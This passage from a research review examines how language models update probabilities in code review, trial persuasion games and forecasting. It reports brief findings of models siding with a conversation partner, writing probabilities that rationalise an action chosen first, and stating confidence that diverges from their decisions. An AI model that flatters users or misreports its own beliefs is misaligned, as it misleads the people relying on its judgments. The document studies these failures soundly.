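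The coin and film settings have exact Bayesian answers. In the other two, the correct answer should not depend on how someone tells the story, so the researchers could check whether the telling changed the model's answer.

With the coin, the models' estimates moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases. Small models stayed too close to 0.50, while larger ones often went too near 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues call the latter over-updating, but the prompt was "Predict the next flip". After 75 heads in 100 flips, the probability of another head is 0.745, and the best prediction is still heads every time. A model that always makes the best prediction will give "heads" a token probability near 1 even if its estimate of the coin's rate of heads is exactly right. Asking for the rate itself would show whether these models overestimate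 it. Small models also gave visibly different estimates when all the flips came in one prompt, so the format accounts for some of their error.

With film ratings, larger models became better at identifying the type of viewer, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the next rating. Part of the remaining error arose because the models saw only the average rating each type gave a film, while the Bayesian calculation they were compared with used the full distribution of ratings.

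Models made some judgments less accurately when they took part in the conversation than when they read the same evidence as observers. In the Reddit disputes, models that replied to the poster leaned towards the poster's side, and in triage, models that took part assessed urgency less accurately. A test that presents all the evidence in one prompt would miss this difference.

### Weak evidence after strong evidence

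The order of arguments can matter as well as their source. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a game from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each transcript into pieces of evidence and rated their strength for each side. Six other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then acted as the court. They received the evidence in three instalments and decided after each one whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one order and last in the other.

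The conviction rate fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The models also convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first. Both patterns persisted when the prompt included an instruction to follow Bayes' rule.

Under Bayes' rule, weak evidence that still points towards guilt must raise the probability of guilt, because its likelihood ratio is above 1. Starting from 0.50, strong evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the probability to 0.91, and weak evidence with a ratio of 1.2 then raises it to 0.92. If the weak evidence repeats what the court already knows, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.91. The order of the evidence does not affect the final probability, because 10 × 1.2 equals 1.2 × 10.

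A court that averaged its evidence would mistakenly treat weak evidence of guilt as helping the defendant. If the strong evidence alone supports a 0.91 probability of guilt and the weak evidence alone supports 0.55, averaging them gives 0.73, which is lower than the probability from the strong evidence alone.

It is less certain that the models made this mistake, because some of the late evidence may really have favoured the defence. Trial transcripts contain testimony for both sides, and sorting it from most to least favourable to conviction puts the defence's best points last. In an 1800 case, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of snatching a banknote from her hand, and an officer later testified that she had been very drunk when she came before the magistrate. A court that heard the officer after her accusation would be right to lower its probability of guilt, and the real jury acquitted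 Gowens. The ratings are also uncertain, since crowdworkers who checked 435 pieces of evidence changed the annotations for 229.

Weak evidence of guilt can justify lowering the probability of guilt if the prosecution chose what to present. A court may reason that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it, so a weak argument suggests that the rest of the case is also weak. The evidence then includes the prosecutor's choice as well as the argument, and the likelihood ratio for the two together can be below 1.

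Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with an early commitment. That could explain a higher conviction rate at the end of the game when the strongest evidence came first. It explains the sharp fall poorly, because a model that discounted the later evidence would keep convicting. Igoe and colleagues also found only small order effects in biology.

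Conviction rates can also exaggerate a change in belief. If many cases are just above the model's threshold for conviction, a small drop in probability reverses many verdicts. GPT-5's threshold appears to have been well above 0.50. After the first instalment of the strongest-first order, it convicted in 87% of cases when instructed to follow Bayes' rule, but in 26% when instructed to move only half as far from its starting belief. From a starting probability of 0.50, a half-sized increase still ends above 0.50, so a threshold of 0.50 would have produced the same verdicts under both instructions.

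A cleaner test would use only evidence that favours the prosecution and record the model's stated probability of guilt after each piece. Cheng and colleagues selected such evidence for another experiment, which tested whether causal links between pieces of evidence make models more likely to convict. Presenting this evidence from strongest to weakest, and telling the model that the order was fixed in advance, would show whether weak evidence of guilt lowers the probability it states.

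## Warning and all-clear cards in code review

In the code-review study by Kudum and colleagues, each model reads a software patch together with a card marked WARNING or CLEAR. The prompt states how often such cards are right, so the likelihood ratio is known, whereas nobody can assign an agreed one to testimony from the Old Bailey.

The patches are an AI coding agent's attempts to fix 360 issues in open-source Python projects. For each issue, the researchers kept one patch that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed, so half of the 720 patches are bad. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex software (GPT/Codex for short). They saw the issue, the complete patch and the code within 40 lines of each change. They couldn't run any code, and they had no memory between calls.

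The study collected 15,792 responses. The simplest prompt, called risk-only, asks for the probability that the patch will fail and a short reason. Other prompts add a card, a base rate or the costs of errors, which also changed the stated probability. The test results are an imperfect standard. In one pair, the patches make identical changes to the working code and differ only in auxiliary files, yet one passed and the other failed.

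Without a card, some reviewers judged patches better than others. On the 200 issues reserved for testing, GPT/Codex gave the failing patch the higher probability in 73.5% of pairs and Grok did so in 63.5%. DeepSeek and Mistral did so in about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a reliable card should have been far more informative to them than their own reading of the code.

### The correct revision for each card

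The cards' stated reliability, q, was 55%, 80% or 95%. A card reads WARNING for a fraction q of failing patches and CLEAR for the same fraction of working ones. A WARNING therefore multiplies the odds of failure by q/(1 − q), and a CLEAR multiplies them by (1 − q)/q.

| Stated reliability | Likelihood ratio of WARNING | Likelihood ratio of CLEAR | 0.50 becomes | 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
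| 55% | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.234 or 0.170 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.500 or 0.059 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.826 or 0.013 |

The cards are invented, so their errors are unrelated to the code. The researchers tested both a WARNING and a CLEAR and weighted the results by how often each card would appear, so luck in the cards could not affect a reviewer's score. For a failing patch and an 80% card, the answer after a WARNING counts for 0.80 of the score and the answer after a CLEAR for 0.20.

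A reviewer that starts at 0.50 and revises correctly lowers its expected Brier score from 0.25 to q(1 − q), where q is the card's accuracy. The expected score is 0.2475 with the 55% card, 0.16 with the 80% card and 0.0475 with the 95% card. The weakest card therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.0025, compared with 0.2025 for the strongest.

### Revising in the prompt or in code

Kudum and colleagues compared two ways of using a card. In one, the reviewer reads the card and states a probability that takes it into account. In the other, code adds the card's weight of evidence to the log-odds of an existing estimate, apparently the reviewer's risk-only probability, though they don't state whether they calibrated it first. The expected Brier score was lower when code did the update, by the amounts shown in the table.

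| Card | DeepSeek | Grok | Mistral | GPT/Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0127 | 0.0059 | 0.0032 | −0.0032 |
| 80% | 0.0552 | 0.0542 | 0.0022 | 0.0455 |
| 95% | 0.2119 | 0.0933 | 0.0033 | 0.0088 |

Revising in code did better than revising in the prompt in 11 of the 12 cells, with an average gain of 0.041 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.055). DeepSeek with the 95% card accounts for 43% of the total gain, and Grok with the same card for another 19%. Without that DeepSeek cell, the average gain falls to 0.026. The median across all 12 cells is 0.011. Mistral did almost as well revising in the prompt as in code.

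DeepSeek's loss of 0.2119 is about as large as the loss from ignoring the card. DeepSeek may have ignored most of the 95% cards, or it may have followed most of them and moved the wrong way on the rest. Answering 0.05 when the correct answer is 0.95 adds 0.81 to the expected Brier score, so doing this for about one card in four would produce the same loss. Random variation is too small to explain the loss. DeepSeek's answers to a repeated prompt differed by 0.154 on average, which would add only about 0.019 to the Brier score if the variation is roughly bell-shaped.

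The results for the 55% card need a different explanation. DeepSeek's loss is five times what the card is worth to a reviewer at 0.50, and GPT/Codex's advantage over code also exceeds the card's value. These differences must come largely from the estimates of the patch itself, which the two methods took from different prompts. The prompts with cards also included a 50% base rate and a decision rule, and the risk-only prompt had neither. The comparison therefore varies the prompt as well as whether the model or code does the arithmetic.

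The reviewers responded to the base rate. When the prompt put the failure rate at 10% instead of 50%, with the same 80% card, the average stated probability fell by between 0.094 (Mistral) and 0.239 (Grok). This change divides the odds of failure by nine, so a reviewer that had no opinion of its own and took the card at face value should go from 0.80 to 0.31 after a WARNING and from 0.20 to 0.03 after a CLEAR, an average fall of 0.33. All four reviewers' averages fell by less than that. This may be under-reaction, but firm opinions about the patches would also make the fall smaller.

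Unsurprisingly, code won most of the cells, since its formula follows directly from the definition of the cards. The size of the gap is more informative, and arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause for at least some reviewers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of past cases with yes-or-no features and known outcomes, then asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 made no errors at medium reasoning effort, the setting Kudum and colleagues used.

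Some models made errors once there were three or five features, partly because the prompt didn't say that the true probability depended on how many features were present. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against a rule that depended on which features were present, the losses shrank.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may no longer need strict software to handle their probability updates. But the prompts in their protein puzzles contained every number the calculation needed. A code reviewer has to form its own estimate of the patch and use the card in the same answer, and it may give the card less weight when the code looks fine. The code-review study also gave each reviewer 60 pure arithmetic problems. Comparing the errors on those problems with the errors on real patches would show how much of the loss comes from combining the two tasks.

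### A warning bias in one model and its opposite in another

If all four reviewers gave too much weight to warnings, a single correction could fix them all. To test this, Kudum and colleagues calculated a normalized WARNING-minus-CLEAR effect for each reviewer.

| Reviewer | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −1.10 | −1.74 to −0.40 |
| Grok | −0.10 | −0.42 to 0.24 |
| Mistral | +1.50 | 0.72 to 2.28 |
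| GPT/Codex | +0.18 | −0.10 to 0.47 |

The paper gives no formula for this measure. It could be the gap between the probabilities after a WARNING and after a CLEAR, divided by the correct gap, so that a perfect reviewer scores 1. The Brier results count against this reading, because it would mean that GPT/Codex moved only 18% as far as it should. From a starting point of 0.50, that would give it a Brier loss of about 0.136 with the 95% card, but its actual loss was 0.0088.

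The measure is more likely to be the size of the response to a WARNING minus the size of the response to a CLEAR, in units of the correct response, so zero means that a reviewer responds equally to both. On this reading, DeepSeek responds more strongly to a CLEAR, Mistral responds more strongly to a WARNING, and the other two show no clear preference. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the reviewers have no common warning bias.

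The four effects average +0.12, which would make the reviewers look nearly unbiased as a group. Subtracting 0.12 from each would leave Mistral at +1.38 and move DeepSeek slightly further from zero, to −1.22. Each reviewer would need its own correction, though two may need none.

Even the individual effects may exaggerate the bias. Suppose adding a card of either colour to the prompt raises a reviewer's log-odds by a constant c, perhaps because the same prompt includes a base rate. If the correct weight of evidence is w, the reviewer's log-odds rise by w + c after a WARNING and fall by w − c after a CLEAR. The difference is 2c, or 2c/w as a multiple of the correct weight. With the 55% card, w is only 0.20, so a c of 0.15 is enough to produce an effect of +1.50, even though it shifts a starting probability of 0.50 by less than four percentage points. With the 95% card, c would have to be 2.2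 to produce the same effect.

If the measure compares answers with the risk-only estimate and gives the weak cards equal influence, it could make a small shift in level look like a large bias. This would also explain why Mistral has the largest effect in the table even though its Brier score barely worsened. A blank card, or one with a stated reliability of 50%, would show the shift directly, much as the blanked-out adviser did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

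With other kinds of evidence, models can lean in a common direction. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that, across eleven model configurations, false assurances about code moved verdicts more on average than false alarms did. Those claims had no stated reliability, and the models could check them against the code. The pattern could therefore arise if models checked alarms but accepted assurances, without any error in weighing a known likelihood ratio. In intensive care, by contrast, Zeng and Zhang found that worsening signs moved Qwen3-8B's estimates further than improving ones.

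### What a real checker's card was worth

The study also included a real card, based on failure scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kudum and colleagues turned each score into a WARNING if it was at least 0.10 and a CLEAR otherwise. They chose this cutoff on one set of patches by maximising the sum of the card's sensitivity (the share of failing patches that get a WARNING) and its specificity (the share of working patches that get a CLEAR). They then measured the card on a second set.

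On the test patches, the sensitivity was 0.545 and the specificity 0.650. The likelihood ratios are therefore

WARNING: 0.545 / (1 − 0.650) = 1.56

CLEAR: (1 − 0.545) / 0.650 = 0.70.

| Patches | Sensitivity | Specificity | WARNING ratio | CLEAR ratio | 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 used to choose the cutoff | 0.513 | 0.725 | 1.87 | 0.67 | 0.65 or 0.40 |
| 160 used to measure the card | 0.488 | 0.562 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.53 or 0.48 |
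| 400 used for testing | 0.545 | 0.650 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 or 0.41 |

The real card was about as informative as an invented card with a stated reliability of 60%. For a reviewer starting at a probability of 0.50, using it correctly would lower the expected Brier score from 0.250 to 0.240. The large gains from coded updates came from cards with reliabilities of 80% and 95%, far better than the available checker.

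The table also shows that likelihood ratios are hard to measure. The first set makes the card look more informative than it is, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best there. The second set avoids this problem but has only 80 failing and 80 working patches, so a rough 95% interval for the WARNING ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.6. That set alone can't establish that a WARNING carries any information about whether a patch fails. A team that based its updates on the second set's ratios, 1.11 and 0.91, would get less than half of the card's value on the test patches.

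Reducing the checker's score to one of two words also wastes information. The full score, once calibrated, had a Brier score of 0.2325 on the test patches, so the card keeps only a little over half of the improvement on 0.25. Kudum and colleagues therefore also combined the full score with the reviewer's own estimate in code, using

combined log-odds = a + b × reviewer's log-odds + c × checker's log-odds.

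They fitted a, b and c on the 320 patches outside the test set. The card update always adds the full weight of evidence, but this method can use weights below 1, which matters when the two sources overlap. They probably do here, since the reviewer and the checker are both language models reading the same patch.

| Reviewer | Reviewer alone | Checker alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.2496 | 0.2325 | 0.2334 |
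| Grok | 0.2420 | 0.2325 | 0.2328 |
| Mistral | 0.2486 | 0.2325 | 0.2336 |
| GPT/Codex | 0.2216 | 0.2325 | 0.2199 |

Combining the reviewer with the checker improved on the reviewer alone by 0.0106 on average, but for three of the four reviewers it was no better than the checker alone. For GPT/Codex, the gain from adding the checker was 0.0017, with an interval that includes zero. More complex formulas didn't reliably help either, because a good formula can't make up for sources that contain little information about which patches fail.

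### When a model has to estimate the likelihood ratio

Papers that recommend calculating updates outside the model have to explain where the likelihoods will come from. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a language model need not be Bayesian itself, as long as the software coordinating models and tools makes decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Such software might run another search only when the expected improvement justifies it. Updating on the results requires an estimate of how much more likely they are if the claim is true than if it is false, and web pages don't come with a stated reliability.

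Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had a language model estimate the missing numbers. The forecasting system answers yes-or-no questions about future events by searching the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes a probability and a summary of the evidence on both sides. It revises the probability by reading and judging, without an explicit formula. To compare this method with Bayes' rule, Murphy replayed the same search results on 80 questions and applied the rule in code.

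Gemini 3 Flash supplied the likelihoods. One call asked it to assume that the answer to the question was yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be. Another call asked the same assuming that the answer was no. The estimated likelihood ratio is

(yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5).

For instance, ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.43. The added 0.5 keeps a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio, and the largest possible ratio is 21. Because successive searches often find the same facts, Murphy also raised every ratio to a power, α, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.35, the ratio of 2.43 shrinks to 1.36.

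Murphy reports results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 0.50 scores 50. The table also shows the results converted back to Brier scores.

| Method | Best α | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only (market price or 0.50) | – | 63.08 | 0.136 |
| Bayes' rule, rating each full search result by itself | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.136 |
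| Bayes' rule, also showing the model its summary of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 64.93 | 0.123 |
| Bayes' rule, using condensed results plus all earlier evidence | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.117 |
| Updating in words | – | 70.38 | 0.088 |

The best version of Bayes' rule achieved about two fifths of the improvement that updating in words did, even though it had the advantage that Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions. When the model rated each search result by itself, the best α was close to zero, so forecasts were most accurate when the code gave the evidence almost no weight. Murphy also asked the model directly for the log likelihood ratio in a single call. This method did worse throughout, with answers that were too large and often had the wrong sign.

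These results are not evidence against coded updates when the ratio is known. They agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that exact updating can do worse than a rule of thumb when the model's likelihoods are poor. A typicality rating is only a stand-in for a likelihood. A routine article about a company may be typical whether its shares rise or fall, and two coarse ratings can easily miss the one detail that distinguishes the cases. The choice of model may also matter, because Gemini 3 Flash supplied the ratings while Murphy's main forecasting results used the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

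A system that updates in words can also reconsider old evidence, which isn't possible with a running product of likelihood ratios. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the system began at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 after finding that the US president had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label, then stayed there through several inconclusive searches. It lowered its probability to 0.28 when it submitted its forecast, on the grounds that the site used static map images that take years to update.

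The answer was no. Most of that last drop came from combining facts the system had already found. A strict Bayesian calculation would have counted each fact once already, so combining them would have changed the probability little. The other four runs did not include the point about static maps, and the five forecasts averaged 0.57. Murphy picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often rethinking of this kind improves a forecast.

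## Error costs that change the stated probability

A change in error costs, unlike a warning or an all-clear, should affect only the decision, not the stated probability of failure. Kudum and colleagues tested whether this holds in a second experiment with the same reviewers and patches.

### Two changed lines

Each prompt shows a patch and a card, and asks for the probability that the patch will fail and for a decision to accept or reject it. The prompt also states that half of all patches fail and that rejecting a working patch costs 1. Only two lines differ between the versions:

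| Line in the prompt | Equal costs | Ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a failing patch | 1 | 10 |
| Reject if the probability of failure is at least | 0.50 | 0.091 (1/11, printed to 12 decimal places) |

Both versions tell the reviewer to reject if its probability exactly equals the threshold.

Kudum and colleagues compared the versions on all 400 test patches, using the real checker's cards. They also used a controlled set of 160 combinations of patch and card, with invented cards that are right 80% of the time. On part of that set, they raised the cost to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.048.

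### More than random variation

On the 400 test patches, the stated probability changed by an average of 14.8 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13.6 for Grok, 16.9 for Mistral and 15.3 for GPT/Codex. DeepSeek gave the same number under both policies for 31% of patches, and the others did so for 8.5% to 11.5%.

Some of this is ordinary variation between calls. To measure it, the researchers sent the same prompt twice for each of 40 controlled combinations.

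| Reviewer | Average change with a new policy | Average change with the same prompt | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.020 (−0.027 to 0.066) |
| Grok | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.038 (0.013 to 0.066) |
| Mistral | 0.114 | 0.046 | 0.068 (0.047 to 0.095) |
| GPT/Codex | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.049 (0.029 to 0.069) |

The excess is clear for Grok, Mistral and GPT/Codex, but DeepSeek's answers vary so much that 40 cases can't settle the question.

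Simple subtraction probably understates the effect of the policy. A real shift sometimes widens a random gap between two answers and sometimes narrows it, so the two don't add up in a straight line. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, subtract squares instead:

excess = √(observed change² − change from noise²).

Applying this formula to the table gives about 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.07 for Grok, 0.10 for Mistral and 0.11 for GPT/Codex. The formula assumes that the shift is independent of the noise and that both have roughly bell-shaped distributions.

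### No common shift towards caution

Signed changes are less sensitive to noise. The table shows the average signed changes on the controlled set, with 95% intervals. It includes a control in which the costs stayed equal and the stated failure rate fell from 50% to 10%.

| Reviewer | Failure rate lowered to 10% | Cost raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.204 (−0.237 to −0.168) | −0.068 (−0.111 to −0.024) |
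| Grok | −0.239 (−0.279 to −0.195) | +0.001 (−0.028 to +0.028) |
| Mistral | −0.094 (−0.112 to −0.076) | −0.079 (−0.102 to −0.057) |
| GPT/Codex | −0.179 (−0.207 to −0.149) | −0.096 (−0.125 to −0.069) |

All four reviewers lowered their estimates when the stated failure rate fell, as they should have. Raising the cost of an error should have had no effect, but it lowered Mistral's estimates almost as much as the lower failure rate did, and GPT/Codex's more than half as much. DeepSeek's estimates also fell by more than chance would explain, so the cost probably affected all four reviewers, although the comparison with repeated calls does not settle whether it affected DeepSeek.

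Grok's average estimate barely changed, but its individual estimates changed more than they did between identical calls. Either its estimates rose for some patches and fell for others, or the new policy made them more variable.

Three of the four reviewers lowered their estimates of failure when the stakes were high, whereas caution would have raised them. Lower estimates make acceptance more likely when a wrong acceptance costs most. The four reviewers showed no common, steady trend as that cost rose from 1 to 10 to 20.

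### Worse than rejecting everything

The benchmark has one working patch and one failing patch for each issue. Let g be the share of working patches that a reviewer accepts and b the share of failing ones. Under the ten-to-one policy, its average loss per issue is

loss = (1 − g) + 10b.

Rejecting every patch sets g and b to zero and has an error cost of 1 per issue, because the working patch is turned away. Accepting every patch has an error cost of 10. To do better than rejecting everything, a reviewer has to accept more than ten working patches for every failing one.

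None of the reviewers managed this. The table compares the losses from their own decisions with the losses when code applied the 0.091 threshold to their stated probabilities.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Code, probabilities from the ten-to-one prompt | Code, probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
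| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT/Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

A loss of 3.74 means GPT/Codex accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, depending on how many working ones it accepted. It had been the best of the four at judging patches when the prompt mentioned no costs.

The losses came mostly from inaccurate probabilities, and misapplying the threshold added little. When code applied the rule to the probabilities from the same prompt, the losses fell by only 0.04 to 0.21. The loss formula implies that at least 26% of the patches to which GPT/Codex gave a failure probability below 0.091 failed.

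Under the same rule, the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt did much better because they were hardly ever below 0.091, so the code accepted almost nothing. The reported losses and acceptance rates imply that the code accepted four working and three failing patches for DeepSeek, eight working and one failing for Mistral, four working and two failing for GPT/Codex, and none for Grok. A reviewer that answered 0.50 every time would have had a loss of exactly 1, as good as Grok's and better than the other three.

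The loss table therefore shows that the ten-to-one prompt produced dangerously low probabilities, but it doesn't show that the equal-cost probabilities were informative. Brier scores are better evidence on that point. When the costs changed from equal to ten to one, the scores rose from 0.255 to 0.273 for DeepSeek, from 0.238 to 0.268 for Grok, from 0.262 to 0.308 for Mistral and from 0.232 to 0.268 for GPT/Codex. Grok and GPT/Codex had been more accurate than a constant 0.50, which scores 0.25, but became less accurate than it under the ten-to-one prompt.

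### Thresholds that reappear as probabilities

Mistral often gave the printed threshold as its probability. On the controlled set, it did so for 37 of the 80 all-clear cards under the ten-to-one policy and never gave that number in the matching equal-cost prompts. When the prompt included the threshold for a cost of 20 instead, Mistral gave that threshold in 18 of 40 cases. DeepSeek repeated the threshold in 1 of 80 cases at a cost of 10 and 4 of 40 at a cost of 20. Grok and GPT/Codex never did.

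A reviewer with no opinion about a patch should state a probability of 0.20 after an all-clear that is right 80% of the time. The ten-to-one policy requires rejection at both 0.20 and the threshold of 0.091, and Mistral rejected the patch every time it gave exactly 0.091 as its probability. Those probabilities were wrong but caused no bad acceptances, so its loss of 2.48 must come from something else.

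The 37 answers that repeated the threshold also explain only part of the fall in Mistral's estimates. If all 37 would otherwise have been 0.20, repeating the threshold lowered Mistral's average over the 160 combinations by 0.025, about a third of the observed fall of 0.079. GPT/Codex's estimates fell more than Mistral's, although none of them exactly matched the threshold.

Kudum and colleagues list three explanations that their data can't separate: copying, anchoring, and choosing the action first. The simplest is copying, where the model repeats a number that appears in the prompt next to the words "probability of failure".

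Anchoring pulls an estimate towards a given number, but the two need not match exactly. The usual test asks a model to compare a quantity with a number and then estimate the quantity. In an example from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), a model first says whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then estimates how many there are. A decision rule has much the same form, since it asks the reviewer to compare its probability with 0.091 and to state that probability. Anchoring could therefore explain why GPT/Codex's estimates fell without matching the threshold. It fits Grok less well, because most estimates lie above 0.091, so a pull towards it should have lowered the average.

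A model may also choose the action first and then write a probability that justifies it, even though the prompt asks for the probability first. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a tool such as a search engine. In some cases they could read the decision from a model's internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its written reasoning.

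A reviewer that works this way could produce both patterns in the code-review data. If it has decided to reject a patch that it thinks will probably work, the threshold is the lowest probability of failure it can state. If it accepts the same patches whatever the costs, it has to state lower probabilities of failure when the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.091. GPT/Codex's losses are compatible with this. Its own decisions led to losses of 0.705 per issue under equal costs and 3.74 under ten to one. It would have had these losses if it made identical decisions under both policies, accepting 63% of the working patches and 34% of the failing ones, which are plausible rates. An easy first test would be to check how often its decision on each patch changed with the policy.

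### How to tell the explanations apart

Kudum and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the cost text, the threshold text and irrelevant numbers separately. A few more changes would make it more decisive. The table lists each explanation's prediction for the shift in the stated probability or for the exact matches.

| Change to the ten-to-one prompt | Copying | Anchoring | Action first |
|---|---|---|---|
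| Keep the costs but remove the printed threshold | Exact matches disappear | The shift mostly disappears | The shift remains if the model can work out the threshold |
| Remove the policy and mention 0.091 as, say, the length of a test run in seconds | Few exact matches | The shift remains | The shift disappears |
| Show the whole policy but ask for no decision | Exact matches remain | The shift remains | The shift shrinks |
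| Tell the reviewer to accept when its probability equals the threshold | Exact matches remain | No change | Exact matches no longer accompany rejections |

The last change is useful because a reviewer that has already decided to reject could no longer use the threshold to justify it.

Testing a policy with the costs reversed would also help distinguish anchoring from a tendency to lower estimates whenever the two costs differ. If rejecting a working patch costs ten times as much as accepting a failing one, the threshold is 0.909. Anchoring should then raise the model's estimates, while the other tendency would lower them again.

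The experiment would need more repeated calls than the original. With 40 combinations, DeepSeek's interval for the excess extends about 0.046 either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.015 would take nearly 400 combinations. The researchers would also have to analyse each reviewer separately, since Mistral may be copying while GPT/Codex does something else.

### Costs without a printed threshold

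Two other studies varied the error costs without stating a threshold in the prompt, so the models did not have the most obvious number to copy. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, student dropout and machine failure. They asked six small open models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, then asked for both a probability and an action. They presented the costs in eight ways, including an insurance premium, a bet, and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depended on the outcome.

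With noise removed by the square-root formula, the probabilities still differed by 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered directly, and by 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned in writing first. Copying a printed threshold can't be the cause of this difference. But unlike both prompts in the code review comparison, the baseline prompt here didn't state costs or ask for a decision, so part of the difference may come from being asked to decide at all, or from reading about a bookmaker.

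The other study, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that ten models' average confidence in their answers stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. The models were given difficult exam questions and school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point, and declining to answer scored zero.

This result is evidence against a general tendency to raise or lower confidence when mistakes matter more. It is weaker evidence that individual answers stayed the same, because averages can hide changes in opposite directions, as Grok's did in code review. The result is also consistent with the printed threshold causing much of the distortion in code review, since the models in this test had no such number to copy or be drawn towards. The small models' shifts suggest that the threshold can't be the only cause.

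### Estimating the risk without the costs

The obvious remedy is to leave the error costs out of the prompt. Kudum and colleagues tested a system that takes the reviewer's probability from the risk-only prompt. Code then calibrates that probability, combines it with the checker's result and applies the threshold. The cost policy can't influence the reviewer's estimate because it isn't in the prompt, and a team can change its costs without prompting the reviewer again.

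The table compares this system with the single prompt. Both received the checker's result as a WARNING or CLEAR card, so neither had a more detailed score.

| Reviewer | Single prompt, equal costs | Code, equal costs | Single prompt, ten to one | Code, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.965 | 0.840 | 2.550 | 1.000 |
| Grok | 0.805 | 0.850 | 1.365 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.815 | 2.480 | 1.000 |
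| GPT/Codex | 0.705 | 0.705 | 3.740 | 1.000 |

At equal costs, the separate system helped DeepSeek considerably and made little difference to the others. The average loss fell from 0.829 to 0.803, and to 0.790 when the code received the checker's full score. The researchers report a larger gain of 0.073, but they compared against the calibrated reviewer without the checker, so that figure reflects the value of the checker more than the value of separating risk from costs. The code also had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to patches with known outcomes.

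When the error costs were ten to one, the separate system avoided the heavy losses by rejecting every patch, for all four reviewers and with or without the checker. A program that rejected every patch without reading it would have done equally well. Separation removed the harm caused by putting the costs in the prompt, but it couldn't provide the information needed to approve any patch safely.

The result was similar on the exam questions. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, outside the model. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores, but every model still scored below the zero it would have earned by never answering.

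Calibration is another weak point, because a low threshold depends on a small range of extreme probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines systems that either act automatically or send an item for human review, which counts as a loss of 1. When a wrong action counted as a loss of 10, the theoretical threshold worked well for a calibrated model, with an average loss of 0.248 per item compared with 0.234 for the best threshold found on the calibration data. When a wrong action counted as a loss of 100, one model's average loss rose from 0.83 with its original probabilities to 1.01 after a standard correction that rescales them all by a single constant, slightly worse than the loss of 1 from sending every item for review.

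A correction to a model's confidence may also fail on new questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) recalibrated small open models' confidence in their answers to quiz questions, then applied a threshold outside the model to decide which answers to give. When Moon calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, a threshold of 0.75 gave worse results than letting the model reply "I abstain".

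A probability elicited separately can also leave out information the model would have used to make a decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this on medical diagnosis by checking whether a model's action helps predict the true condition once its stated probability is known. The action did help, so the stated probability left out some of the model's information, but it helped only a little for the strongest models.

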